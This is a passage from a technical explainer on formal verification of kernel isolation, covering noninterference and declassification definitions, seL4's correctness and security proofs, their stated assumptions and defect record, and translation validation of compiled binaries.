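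*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) explains that even this definition can accept a machine that leaks the order of events. Suppose guests A and B each have a separate filter in front of the network. A sends, B sends, and then both filters forward. The new purge keeps all four actions in their original order, so a machine that reveals to the network which guest sent first would satisfy the definition, although neither filter had that information.

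Van der Meyden's stronger definition, called TA-security, sets an upper limit on what each domain may learn. The limit starts out empty and grows with each action x, whose owner is v:

ta(u, αx) = (ta(u, α), ta(v, α), x) if v → u, and otherwise ta(u, αx) = ta(u, α).

When a filter forwards something, the network may receive at most the fact that the filter acted and the information the filter was allowed to have at that moment. A machine is secure if, whenever ta(u, α) = ta(u, β), domain u observes the same thing after α as after β. In the example, swapping the order in which A and B send does not change the value of ta for the network, so it must not change what the network observes. Rushby's unwinding conditions already imply this stronger property, so proofs that used them did not need repair.

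None of these definitions limits what the filter lets through, so a filter that forwards every byte satisfies the policy. Rushby leaves the filter's behaviour as a separate problem.

### Stating what may leak

*Declassification* is a stated exception to noninterference. An exception can limit what a guest releases (a total but not the individual entries), who may release it, where it may pass (only through a filter) and when (only after an approval). Goguen and Meseguer had already given examples of some of these limits. In one, commands that change permissions have no effect unless a designated security officer issues them. In another, a user's command has no effect until someone with the authority grants the right to use it.

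TA-security compares two runs, and the same form works for exceptions:

> For all runs α and β, if α and β agree on the inputs that A may know about and on the values released to A, then A observes the same thing in both.

To permit the shared counter, we define the inputs as the actions of A and the scheduler, and the released values as the values of n that A reads. The counter machine now satisfies the property, which still rules out other leaks. For example, if a bug made `get_A` return b, the property would fail, because B could store 7 in one run and 8 in the other without changing the count.

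But B can still send A the 128-bit key through the counter, and the theorem would still hold. Whoever approved the exception probably assumed an honest B, whose number of writes reveals little, but a hostile guest can choose that number to encode any message.

In the extreme case, the released values include everything A observes. The property then requires only that if A observes the same thing in both runs, A observes the same thing in both runs, which is true of every machine, including one with no isolation. A less obvious version is an exception for "all values that the kernel returns", which could cover memory the kernel copied from another guest by mistake. One way to test a theorem, whether for the toy machine or for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, is to describe a plausible leaky machine and check whether it would violate the theorem's isolation property. Goguen and Meseguer similarly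 considered it unnecessarily dangerous for system designers to exempt "trusted processes" from the policy, and wanted a precise policy for these processes as well.

Their model also leaves out what A can infer from information it is allowed to see. If A knows that B stores one number per customer, A can use the counter to work out how many customers B has.

### Why refinement can destroy secrecy

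A correct implementation of a secure specification may still leak. For example, the specification of the two-guest machine could include a command `pick_A` that may return either 0 or 1. When a command has more than one possible answer, the natural definition of isolation compares sets of possible answers. Here the set is {0, 1} whatever B does, so the specification looks secure.

Now suppose a programmer implements `pick_A` by returning the last bit of b. The specification allows every answer this program gives, so the program refines the specification and a functional correctness proof succeeds. Yet A can read part of B's memory. Refinement removes possible behaviours, and this specification kept b secret only because both answers were possible. Refinement does preserve integrity, because if no run that the specification allows corrupts B's memory, then no run of the implementation does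 either.

The simplest remedy is a specification that determines everything a guest can observe. Each sequence of actions then has only one possible observable result, which the implementation must reproduce, so noninterference carries over to the implementation. The frame allocator's specification, which allowed any free frame, could instead require the lowest free frame in the caller's own pool. Requiring the lowest frame removes the choice, and separate pools keep the result from depending on which frames other guests have taken.

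If a system needs random choices, Eggert and van der Meyden suggest modelling the source of randomness as an extra agent in the policy. `pick_A` would then get its bit from a coin-tossing domain C, with an edge from C to A but none from B to C. An implementation that used b as the coin would violate the policy. These methods require more from the specification, but secrecy proofs for real kernels are possible despite the problem. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, lists a proof of information-flow security for the kernel's source code in *The seL4 verification project*.

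Designers also use "refinement" to mean splitting a component into parts, such as a filter into a parser and a checker. This kind of refinement adds detail to the policy and does not involve choosing among permitted answers. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) studies it separately.

### What the model leaves out

Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* list assumptions behind the 1982 definition: the initial state contains no secrets, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through outputs. The first assumption fails for a virtual machine that starts from a saved image with a password in memory. Purging B's commands doesn't remove the password, so both runs contain it and the comparison can miss a leak. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* introduced *nonleakage* to complement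 noninterference. Nonleakage deals with this problem by comparing runs that start from different states.

The two-guest machine also orders events but gives them no durations. Eggert and van der Meyden's model assumes that agents have no shared clock and cannot tell how long an observation lasted. A real guest often can. If storing a large number takes B longer and delays the next `tick`, A can notice that its turn started late. The model can include this with a clock variable that every action advances by its duration and that A can read. B's commands then change something in A's view, so local respect fails as it did with the counter.

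The model also cannot represent a kernel operation that never finishes, because step always gives a next state. If the kernel looped forever whenever B stored 13, A would never run again, and anyone waiting for A's reply could guess that B had stored 13. The verifier therefore has to prove separately that every kernel operation finishes.

The processor also has state that a, b and turn do not describe. Its caches hold recently used data, so B's memory accesses can affect how quickly A's later ones finish. If the model has no caches, no view can include them, and the theorem holds even if the real caches leak. A verifier can add caches to the model, but then has to check all three conditions for them too, and needs an accurate description of how the hardware behaves.

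## What has been proved about the seL4 microkernel, and what is assumed?

seL4 is a microkernel whose C code has a machine-checked proof of functional correctness. On some processors, further proofs show that it protects the integrity and confidentiality of the programs running on it. All these proofs assume that certain code and hardware work correctly, and a release in July 2026 fixed two faults in the assumed code that affected verified configurations.

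A small kernel is short enough to verify, but its size alone doesn't make it secure. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after seL4's code and proofs, reports in *seL4 News* that the project finished its first proof of the C code on 29 July 2009. The team did so by removing the last "sorry", Isabelle/HOL's word for a step that is assumed but not yet proved.

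### Capabilities

A program on seL4 can access anything, including memory, only through a *capability*, a reference to a kernel object together with rights to use it. The kernel stores capabilities in numbered slots that programs cannot write to. A program refers to a capability by its slot number, and the call fails if the slot is empty.

Suppose guest A runs the script from the sales example, and a separate program D looks after `sales.db`. Whoever sets up the system could hand out these capabilities:

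| Program | Slot | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A's own memory |
| A | 2 | Send on the endpoint `requests` |
| A | 3 | Receive on the endpoint `answers` |
| D | 1 | D's own memory, which holds `sales.db` |
| D | 2 | Receive on `requests` |
| D | 3 | Send on `answers` |

seL4 has no `openat`, because the kernel contains no file system. Programs instead pass messages through a kernel object called an *endpoint*. To read the sales figures, A makes a system call that names slot 2 and carries a short message. The kernel checks that A's slot 2 holds a capability with the right to send to the endpoint. If D is waiting on the endpoint, the kernel copies the message to D and lets it run, and D selects the rows to return. None of A's slots refers to D's memory, so A cannot ask the kernel to write there.

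### How programs get memory

Most kernels allocate memory from a shared pool whenever a program opens a file or starts a thread. As with the frame allocator described earlier, guests that share such a pool can learn about each other through it, and one guest can use it all up.

seL4 has no shared pool. When the kernel finishes starting up, it gives the first user program capabilities to all the remaining memory, called *untyped* memory. To create an object, a program names a piece of untyped memory and asks the kernel to *retype* part of it as a frame, page table, thread or endpoint, for example. A 64-kilobyte piece has room for sixteen 4-kilobyte objects, perhaps one page table and fifteen frames. A seventeenth request fails.

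If the first program gives A and B separate pieces of memory, whether A's requests succeed depends only on what A has already created. The kernel stores even its records about A's threads in A's piece, so A cannot use up memory that the kernel needs for B.

The kernel must keep objects from overlapping. If the same 4 kilobytes served both as a page table and as a frame that A could write to, A could edit the table and map any memory in the machine. So the kernel reuses a piece of untyped memory only when no capability to the old objects remains. A program can delete every capability derived from the piece, including copies that other programs hold, by *revoking* it. Isolation depends on this bookkeeping, so the proofs have to cover it.

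### From the C code up to the specification

The functional correctness proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in how much they leave open, as the scheduler of 2009 shows:

| Description | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Picks any thread that is able to run |
| Executable design | Searches lists of threads, from the highest priority to the lowest |
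| C code | Does the same search with pointers and arrays |

The team wrote the executable design in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, and translated it automatically into Isabelle/HOL. A separate tool does the same for the C code.

One refinement proof connects the C code to the design, and a second connects the design to the abstract specification. Each proof uses a relation R that says when a concrete state c represents an abstract state a. For the scheduler, R could require that the linked lists in memory contain the same threads as the lists in the design, in the same order. The proof then shows for each kernel operation:

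> If R(a, c) holds and the concrete kernel can go from c to c′, then the abstract kernel can go from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds.

Applying this to each operation in turn shows that every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows. The team also had to show that the code never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as following a null pointer. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the result also rules out buffer overflows and memory leaks.

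The statement would not hold for arbitrary states, because a corrupted list could lead the code to any memory address. The team therefore also had to prove invariants, such as that a capability to a thread always points to memory that holds a thread.

In 2009 the team reported a proof of about 200,000 lines covering about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. Verifying the C code exposed 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. The verified code has since grown to about 10,000 lines, and for some configurations a further proof connects it to the compiler's output.

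### Integrity

Functional correctness does not by itself show that A cannot change D's memory, because the specification might permit it. In 2011 the team proved an integrity theorem about the specification. The theorem uses an access-control policy, a graph that assigns each object to an owner and states what each owner may do to the others. In simplified form:

> If all capabilities are within the policy, and the kernel takes a step on behalf of A, then it changes only objects that the policy lets A change, and only in permitted ways.

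A companion theorem shows that all capabilities are still within the policy after the step. Both theorems then apply to the next step, so the result holds for runs of any length, whatever instructions A executes. In the sales example, A can affect D only by delivering a message when D is waiting for one. Integrity is a property of single runs, so refinement extends it to the C code.

The policy is an input to the theorem. If the set-up program gives A a writable capability to one of D's frames, the policy has to include that access, and the theorem then offers no protection for the frame. The seL4 Foundation says that isolated components must not have write access to each other. Similarly, if A could send D capabilities as well as data through `requests`, the theorem would treat A and D as one owner and would not guarantee that either is protected from the other.

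Developers can make mistakes less likely by describing the intended capabilities in a language called capDL. A separate program, the system initialiser, then creates those capabilities when the machine starts. The initialiser has its own proof, but the list of verified configurations includes it for only one 32-bit Arm board.

### Confidentiality and processor time

The information-flow theorem followed in 2013. It is a form of nonleakage, which means that if two runs start in states that look the same to A, they continue to look the same to A unless the policy allows information to reach A.

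The 2009 specification was too permissive for this purpose because it allowed the scheduler to pick any thread. This left the same loophole as the `pick_A` command, so the team first had to rewrite the specification to make such choices deterministic.

The theorem also requires seL4's *domain scheduler*, which gives each group of threads, called a domain, a fixed time slot. Under ordinary priority scheduling, A may be able to detect when B is idle, because A then gets to run sooner. The domain scheduler prevents this by leaving the processor idle until B's slot is over if B's domain has nothing to run. Confidentiality holds between domains, but not between threads in the same domain. Fixed slots can cause long delays. With 100 mutually distrustful guests in separate domains and slots of 10 milliseconds, each guest would wait 990 milliseconds between turns, even if the other 99 were idle.

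The 2013 proof also excluded device interrupts, since an interrupt meant for B could arrive during A's slot. Drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead. Developers used to fix the schedule when they built the kernel, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) added a way to configure it while the system runs. Any program with the authority to configure the schedule then belongs to the trusted computing base.

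The seL4 Foundation counts availability among the proved security properties, meaning that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows from the separate pieces of untyped memory. Access to processor time depends more on how the system is set up. Within one domain, a high-priority thread that never pauses can keep lower-priority threads from running. The *mixed-criticality* version of the kernel (MCS) addresses this by requiring each thread to have a capability to a budget of processor time, for example 2 milliseconds in every 10. The kernel stops a thread when it has used up its budget. According to the Foundation's *seL4 releases*, MCS has been a build option of the main kernel since version 11.0.0.

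### Which configurations have proofs

The same source files produce different kernels because a preprocessor selects the lines that apply to the chosen processor and options before compilation. The proofs are about the preprocessed text, so the seL4 Foundation supplies build files for its verified configurations. Changing an option in one of these files can produce a kernel that no proof covers.

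The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, as of May 2026, with proofs announced by 30 October 2026. In hypervisor mode, the kernel can use the processor's support for virtual machines.

| Processor | Hypervisor mode | Floating point | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 6) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 8M Mini) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
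| 32-bit Arm (Tegra K1, Exynos 5) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, MCS (i.MX 6) | No | No | Design only, not C code | No |
| 64-bit Arm (Tegra X2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | No | No | Yes, without fast path | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, MCS (HiFive) | No | No | Yes, completed in 2026 | No |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes | Yes, without fast path | No |

The *fast path* is a shorter route through the kernel for the most common messages. An operator who switches it on for x86 or RISC-V to speed up messages is no longer running the verified configuration.

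Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed both sets of proofs in 2026. By release 16.0.0 in July, it had proved functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V, and work on the 64-bit Arm version was under way. Between then and the end of October, the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* that Proofcraft had added confidentiality to its earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity for AArch64 (64-bit Arm). An older copy of the Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* listed the full stack of proofs only for the i.MX 6 platform.

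The 64-bit Arm result is the most useful for running agents' code, because it covers the only configuration with hypervisor mode, floating-point support and both security proofs. Operators can also choose boards that aren't in the table. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), every Arm platform that seL4 supports has a verified configuration, though the notes don't list which properties each one has.

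Much less has been proved about seL4 on x86, which many servers use. The functional correctness proof there doesn't cover hypervisor mode, so running Linux in virtual machines requires an unverified configuration. As of October 2026, MCS, which provides individual time budgets, has no security proofs on any processor, so anyone who wants those budgets must give up the proofs of integrity and confidentiality.

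### More than one core

No multicore configuration of seL4 has a proof. The existing proofs assume that nothing else interrupts the steps of a kernel operation. If several cores share one seL4 kernel, a lock lets only one of them run most kernel code at a time, but guests on the other cores keep running and changing memory. The lock code also needs a proof, because a single-core proof cannot rule out multicore faults in it. For example, release 16.0.0 fixed a fault in the x86 code that handles waiting for the lock, which could corrupt the address at which a thread would resume.

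Developers can avoid sharing one kernel across cores by running a separate single-core copy of seL4 on each. Version 14.0.0 added a way for these copies to signal each other on Arm. Each copy could have its own verified configuration, but its proof would apply only if the other copies didn't access its memory. That depends on dividing the memory correctly at start-up, which the ordinary single-core proofs don't cover.

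### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the assumptions in unusual detail. Several are about code that most programmers would consider part of the kernel.

The kernel contains about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on Arm and a similar amount on other processors. This code runs when a program enters or leaves the kernel and when the kernel controls hardware directly. The entry code must save a guest's registers before another guest runs. If it missed one, the second guest could read or change a value belonging to the first, even though the proof about the C code would still be valid.

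The processor must behave as the formal model predicts, run within its operating limits and be free of tampering. A processor flaw, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, can break the guarantee.

The kernel must actively manage some hardware, especially the caches and the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), where the processor keeps copies of recent page-table entries. In the earlier example, a page table mapped page 5 to frame 0x9F. If the kernel deletes that entry but leaves the copy in the TLB, the guest may still reach frame 0x9F after the kernel has given it to someone else. The proofs leave out the caches and the TLB. They assume that the code managing them works and that these management operations don't affect how the kernel behaves.

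About 1,200 lines of boot code are outside the proofs, so the proofs assume that the kernel starts in a correct state. If the boot code handed out two overlapping pieces of untyped memory, two guests could share a frame even if every later operation followed its specification. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification.

The treatment of virtual memory is partly proved and partly assumed. The proofs cover how the kernel sets up page tables for its guests. The kernel's own memory accesses also go through page tables, but the model of C treats memory as a plain array in which a value doesn't change until the program overwrites it. The seL4 team worked out the conditions under which this model is accurate and proved that the kernel meets them. No machine-checked proof shows that the list of conditions is complete, and the seL4 Foundation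 acknowledges that human error is possible here.

The assumption about DMA is the hardest to satisfy in a system that needs a disk or a network. No verified configuration covers the IOMMU, so the proofs assume either that no device uses DMA or that devices using it behave properly. If D's disk driver gave the controller a wrong address, incoming data could overwrite the kernel. The driver is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the Foundation says it must be verified for the proof to carry over. On some processors, even a driver that doesn't use DMA may halt the system by writing to a read-only device register.

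Finally, the confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The Foundation says this is known to be false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing channels. This omission does not affect functional correctness or integrity.

Relying on the proofs also requires trusting the logic and the proof assistant. These assumptions are much safer than the others. Isabelle/HOL accepts a theorem only if a small core of the program can check it, and a separate checker can recheck the result.

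### The defect record

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defect since the team completed the integrity proofs. During that time, people have used the kernel in real products, and developers have run hundreds of tests on every code change. This is a self-report, but the code is public and finding a counterexample would bring a researcher wide recognition.

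CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, provides similar evidence. The Foundation quotes researchers who spent about six processor-years testing it with random programs. CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find a case where it produced wrong code.

Still, the zero for seL4 depends on what counts as verified code. Faults have appeared in every class of code that the proofs leave out, and the Foundation says so. These are the main security faults described in recent release notes:

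| Release | Where the fault was | Possible effect | Affected a verified configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (July 2024) | Interrupts for virtual machines, multicore Arm | Kernel crash | No |
| 14.0.0 (November 2025) | Records of virtual processors, x86 | Kernel crash | No |
| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Cache maintenance, 32-bit Arm | Kernel crash | Yes |
| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Entry into a virtual machine, 64-bit x86 | Attacker's code runs with kernel privilege | No |
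| 16.0.0 (July 2026) | Switching between guests, Arm in hypervisor mode | One guest kernel changes another's register | Yes |

The first row comes from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). The worst fault was the escape from an x86 virtual machine, which the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates as critical. A guest could exploit it only with help from a malicious virtual machine monitor, which runs as a user program on seL4. A verified kernel should contain a monitor that a guest has taken over, but this fault could have let the monitor take control of the whole machine. The fault does not contradict the proofs, because they exclude x86 virtualization.

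The crash in cache maintenance is more relevant to the proofs, which assumed that cache maintenance could not affect the kernel's behaviour. In some circumstances it could stop the kernel altogether. The fault affected all earlier versions of the kernel on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including the i.MX 6 configuration, which has the longest list of proved properties. The Foundation says it tests assumed code such as caching particularly densely, but nobody fixed this fault until 2026.

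Whether a component could have caused the crash depends on the capabilities the system gives it. Systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, two frameworks in which developers fix the components in advance, do not give components enough authority to cause it. A component with its own untyped memory could have obtained that authority, and an agent platform that lets guests create new processes might well have given them such memory.

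The register fault had a smaller effect. The register holds the result when a guest's kernel asks the processor to translate an address. With particular timing, one guest could change the value before another had read it. This did not affect ordinary applications, and the Foundation rates the severity as medium, but it was a breach of integrity between guests in the everyday sense. The Foundation can still report no integrity defects in verified code because the proof assumes the switching code is correct. An operator would probably care more about which failures can occur in a verified configuration than about whether the faulty code was proved or assumed correct, and by that standard there has been at least one integrity defect.

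The two faults in verified configurations were in areas covered by the published assumptions, and neither gave a guest access to another guest's memory, according to the release notes. The proofs have helped to find faults in new features. Work on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm uncovered a fault that could undo a virtual machine monitor's changes to timer registers, and release 14.0.0 fixed it. Some of the faults fixed in release 16.0.0 were found during the MCS proofs.

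### The 2026 audit

For release 17.0.0, which the Foundation had announced by 30 October 2026, developers concentrated on the code that the proofs leave out. They fixed faults in unverified configurations and audited the code assumed to be correct in verified ones. In its announcement, the Foundation recommends upgrading because of security-relevant changes, and thanks Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for reporting "a number of these issues". It doesn't say how many, how serious they were, or whether an AI model found them.

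An AI model may well have been involved. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that 5,087 findings from its models had gone to software maintainers by 2 November 2026, though some may be false positives. The total covers many projects and does not show how many of the findings concern seL4.

Outside experts had examined code that the proofs assume is correct before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a potential problem with TLB instructions on one Arm processor, which the developers removed in release 13.0.0. As far as they could tell, the instructions had no effect on the machines seL4 supported.

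Proofs make this kind of audit easier because they narrow down where auditors need to look. For a verified configuration, the main targets are the 340 or so lines of assembly, the 1,200 lines of boot code and the routines that manage hardware. An auditor of ordinary Linux has no comparable reason to skip the rest of the kernel. Attackers can use the same list, and models that are good at finding bugs may help them too.

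The seL4 Foundation's *Releases* says that the project provides bug fixes only for the latest version, so an operator can't install a verified version once and leave it alone. Each release comes with a file that identifies the matching proofs and the version of Isabelle/HOL needed to check them, so an operator can upgrade without losing the proofs. Upgrading does take work, because every release from 14.0.0 to 17.0.0 made changes that can break existing programs. Build settings also need checking. Until release 16.0.0, the default settings for 32-bit Arm in hypervisor mode differed from those used in verification, so a developer who accepted the defaults could have built a kernel that the proofs did not cover.

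## Do the proofs reach the machine code that runs?

seL4's proofs reach the machine code on one or two of the processors it supports, if the operator builds the kernel with the right compiler settings. On the others, the proofs stop at the C source, and the operator has to trust a compiler to translate it correctly. seL4's usual compiler is GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and, in Heiser's view, probably has bugs. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) reports that a random-testing study found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers but failed to break CompCert's code generation. Even with a bug-free compiler, a proof may not hold for the machine code if the compiler interprets C differently than the proof does.

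### How a compiler can delete a safety check

Suppose a kernel uses this function to check that a guest's request ends before `LIMIT`, the end of the guest's memory:

```c
int range_ok(int start, int len) {
    if (start < 0 || len < 0) return 0;
    if (start + len < start) return 0;   /* overflow? */
    return start + len <= LIMIT;
}
```

An `int` usually holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If a guest requests 1,000 bytes starting at 2,147,483,000, the sum exceeds that limit, and typical hardware wraps it around to −2,147,483,296. The programmer added the overflow test to catch this.

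But the C standard leaves signed overflow *undefined*, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Adding a non-negative `len` then can't make `start` smaller, so the compiler may delete the test. The last line then compares −2,147,483,296 with `LIMIT` and accepts the request. A proof that treated C addition as wrapping around would have shown that the function rejects it.

The seL4 proofs avoid this problem. The tool that translates the C code into Isabelle/HOL inserts a *guard*, a condition that the team must prove, before each operation that C restricts. Here the guard requires that `start + len` does not overflow. A guest can choose values that make the sum overflow, so the proof would fail until the programmer replaced the last two lines with a test such as `start <= LIMIT && len <= LIMIT - start`. Other guards rule out null pointers and division by zero.

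### Checking the compiler's output

Guards don't help if the compiler makes a mistake. *Translation validation* deals with mistakes by checking each compiled program against its source, so nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct. One of Sewell and colleagues' examples is a function that averages two unsigned numbers by returning `(i + j) / 2`. GCC turns it into three Arm instructions, which add two registers, shift the result right by one bit and return. The check works like this:

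1. A decompiler in the proof assistant HOL4 looks up each instruction in a formal model of the processor and proves what it does to registers and memory. Combining these facts gives a mathematical function, avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1, and a theorem that the three instructions compute it.
2. Another tool converts the C function into a graph whose nodes can only assign a value, branch or call a function. Each guard becomes a branch to a special exit called Err. The decompiled function goes into the same graph language.
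3. The tool pairs the two functions using the calling convention, which fixes where arguments and results go. Here `i` is in register r0 and `j` in r1, and the result comes back in r0. If a function calls others, the tool assumes that those pairs match and checks them separately.
4. Loops need extra work. The tool can unroll a loop that runs, say, four times. For longer loops, it searches for a point that both versions reach once per round and for a relation between their variables there. If the C code counts i = 0, 1, 2 while the machine code steps through 4-byte items, the relation might be address = base + 4i. The tool proves by induction that it holds in every round.
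5. An SMT solver looks for inputs that match on both sides and keep the C function away from Err, but make the results differ or the machine code fail. If it reports that none exist, the pair matches for all inputs.

The solver can ignore runs that reach Err because the functional correctness proof has already shown that they can't happen. The two proofs also use the same formal version of the C code. According to Sewell and colleagues, it therefore no longer matters whether the compiler or the proof follows the C standard, as long as they agree on this program.

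A second example in the paper is meant to average eight numbers, but the printed version contains a mistake. The C code divides the sum by 2, while the machine code shifts it by three bits, which divides by 8. Given eight ones, the C function returns 4 and the machine code returns 1, so a solver would reject the pair.

The check doesn't show whether the C code is correct. The two-number average returns 0 when both inputs are 2^31, because the sum wraps round to zero. The machine code also returns 0, so it passes. The functional correctness proof is meant to catch that error.

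### How much of seL4 passed

GCC's setting `-O1` optimises code moderately, and `-O2` does so more aggressively. Sewell and colleagues tried both on the kernel for 32-bit Arm:

| | `-O1` | `-O2` |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

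Decompiling with full proofs took another six to eight hours. Of the 26 functions abandoned at `-O1`, 21 control hardware directly, and the functional correctness proof also excludes them. Three more run only at start-up and contain nested loops, which the tool couldn't handle. The other two are part of the fast path.

At `-O2`, the compiler merged hardware operations into many more functions. Most of the 18 failures occurred because GCC had rearranged a loop so much that the tool found no matching points, which doesn't mean the compiled code was wrong. Using `-O1` to get the proof made system calls 15–20% slower.

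The team found no compiler bug that affected seL4, though it had worked around some in earlier years. It did find places where the proof's interpretation of C differed from the compiler's. For example, C lets a compiler assume that pointers to incompatible types never refer to the same memory. The seL4 proofs had not addressed this rule, which the kernel has to break when it retypes memory. The team exempted the function that clears memory during retyping and added stronger guards for the rest of the code. The comparison then showed that the exemption had not led GCC to produce wrong code.

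### Which processors have it in 2026

In 2021 the team announced that it had extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V. The move to 64 bits made the solvers' task much harder, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with word size (microkerneldude, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, 2021).

It is unclear whether the RISC-V result still applies to current kernels. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes toolchains for both ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. The seL4 Foundation's May 2026 list gives binary correctness only for the i.MX 6, a 32-bit Arm chip, where the proof covers all the verified C code.

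Maintenance may explain the difference. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, September 2025) lists catching up with changes to seL4 and GCC among the remaining work. Spinale was rewriting the tool with seL4 Foundation funding. The part that checks a proof was complete, but the part that searches for loop relations wasn't. Support for 64-bit Arm and `-O2` was a later goal. He presented the project again as a poster, according to the Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), but the abstract gives no results. A March 2026 copy of the Foundation's *Development Roadmap* has no entry for binary verification on any processor.

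So neither the 64-bit Arm configuration, which suits agents best, nor the x86 one has a published proof for its binary. The missing proof is probably a smaller risk than an unverified driver with DMA, because a compiler error would have to fall within a small kernel, get past the tests and give a guest something it could exploit. But such errors do occur, and the seL4 Foundation reports small defects involving compiler assumptions even in verified configurations. A binary proof would also protect against a tampered-with compiler.

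### Using a verified compiler

CompCert's developers instead proved once, in Rocq, that whenever the compiler compiles a program, the output does only what the source allows, so nobody has to run a long comparison after each build.

The seL4 team tried CompCert on the kernel and was not satisfied. CompCert's formal version of C is in Rocq and seL4's is in Isabelle/HOL, and nobody has proved that they agree. They are most likely to differ where a kernel deliberately breaks the C standard. In reply to a reader, the blog microkerneldude said that CompCert also produces slower code than GCC and mentioned bugs in its unverified front end. Another reader replied that later versions had verified that part. CompCert's output is assembly language, so an ordinary assembler and linker still have to turn it into machine code. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, was designed around a version of CompCert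 from the start, so it did not have to reconcile two versions of C.

CakeML is a verified compiler for a high-level functional language, and its proof extends to machine code. Trustworthy Systems considers it suitable for applications. Verified drivers also need trustworthy compilation to machine code, and for them the group is developing Pancake, a low-level language whose compiler reuses the later stages of CakeML's. By the 2026 summit, the group considered Pancake mature enough for its engineers to start porting components from C.

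Engineers can prove Pancake programs correct by hand in a proof assistant or translate them for Viper, a verifier based on SMT solvers. Using Viper takes less work, but engineers must then also trust the translator and Viper itself. At the same summit, the company Galois described verifying an existing Ethernet driver in C with a tool called CN. This was quicker than rewriting the driver, but the proof is about the C code, so it doesn't cover the compiler's output.

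### Proving the machine code directly

Engineers can also prove properties of the machine code directly, as Kit's developers did. This is laborious, but it works for code that has no C source, such as seL4's assembly routines.

Proofs about machine code depend on a formal model of the processor. Researchers now write many such models in a language called Sail, including the official formal model of RISC-V and a model of Arm's architecture derived from Arm's own machine-readable description. These models are huge because a single instruction's behavior can depend on dozens of settings.

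Islaris, a research tool from 2022, simplifies proofs about machine code. It fixes known settings, such as the privilege level, and runs each instruction through a model of the instruction set with symbols in place of numbers. This eliminates most of the model's cases, and the engineer proves the code correct in Rocq from the few steps that remain. Its developers have applied it to short routines, not to a whole kernel.

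seL4's translation validation uses older models. The Arm one grew out of a project that began in 2000, in which the researcher Anthony Fox proved that an actual processor design, the ARM6, implemented its instruction set. No such proof connects the later versions to modern chips, so Fox and Myreen tested them against real hardware instead.

### What each route still trusts

| Route | What the proof covers | What remains trusted |
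|---|---|---|
| Translation validation | One finished binary | Processor model, SMT solvers, parts of the comparison tool, loading into memory |
| CompCert | Every program it compiles, down to assembly | Its formal versions of C and assembly, the assembler, the linker |
| CakeML and Pancake | Every program they compile, down to machine code | Processor model, linking with outside code, loading |
| Islaris | The chosen machine code | Processor model, the tool that simplifies it, an SMT solver |

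The linker is missing from the first row because the decompiler starts from the linked file. If the linker connected a call to the wrong function, the comparison would fail. The program that copies the file into memory can still introduce an error.

The SMT solvers are a weak point in translation validation. seL4's toolchain uses two, Z3 and SONOLAR, and the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that neither offers the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL. A solver bug matters only if it makes the solver miss a real mismatch between the C code and the binary. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C* describes work in progress to repeat the check inside Isabelle/HOL, which would have removed most of this risk. The 2013 version of the toolchain also lacked a proof that it converted decompiled functions into the graph language correctly.

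### What Rust projects assume

Firecracker and several other isolation layers use Rust. A proof about Rust code normally leaves the standard compiler, rustc, in the trusted computing base. Kani, for example, analyses an intermediate form that rustc produces, so its results don't cover the later steps that generate machine code.

Many verification tools also rely on rustc's *borrow checker*, which rejects programs that might use memory after freeing it. At any moment, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. If a program takes a reference to a value, replaces the value and then uses the old reference, rustc reports an error. *RustCompCert* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that verification tools assume this memory safety so that their proofs can focus on what the program does. A fault in the borrow checker could therefore invalidate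 those proofs.

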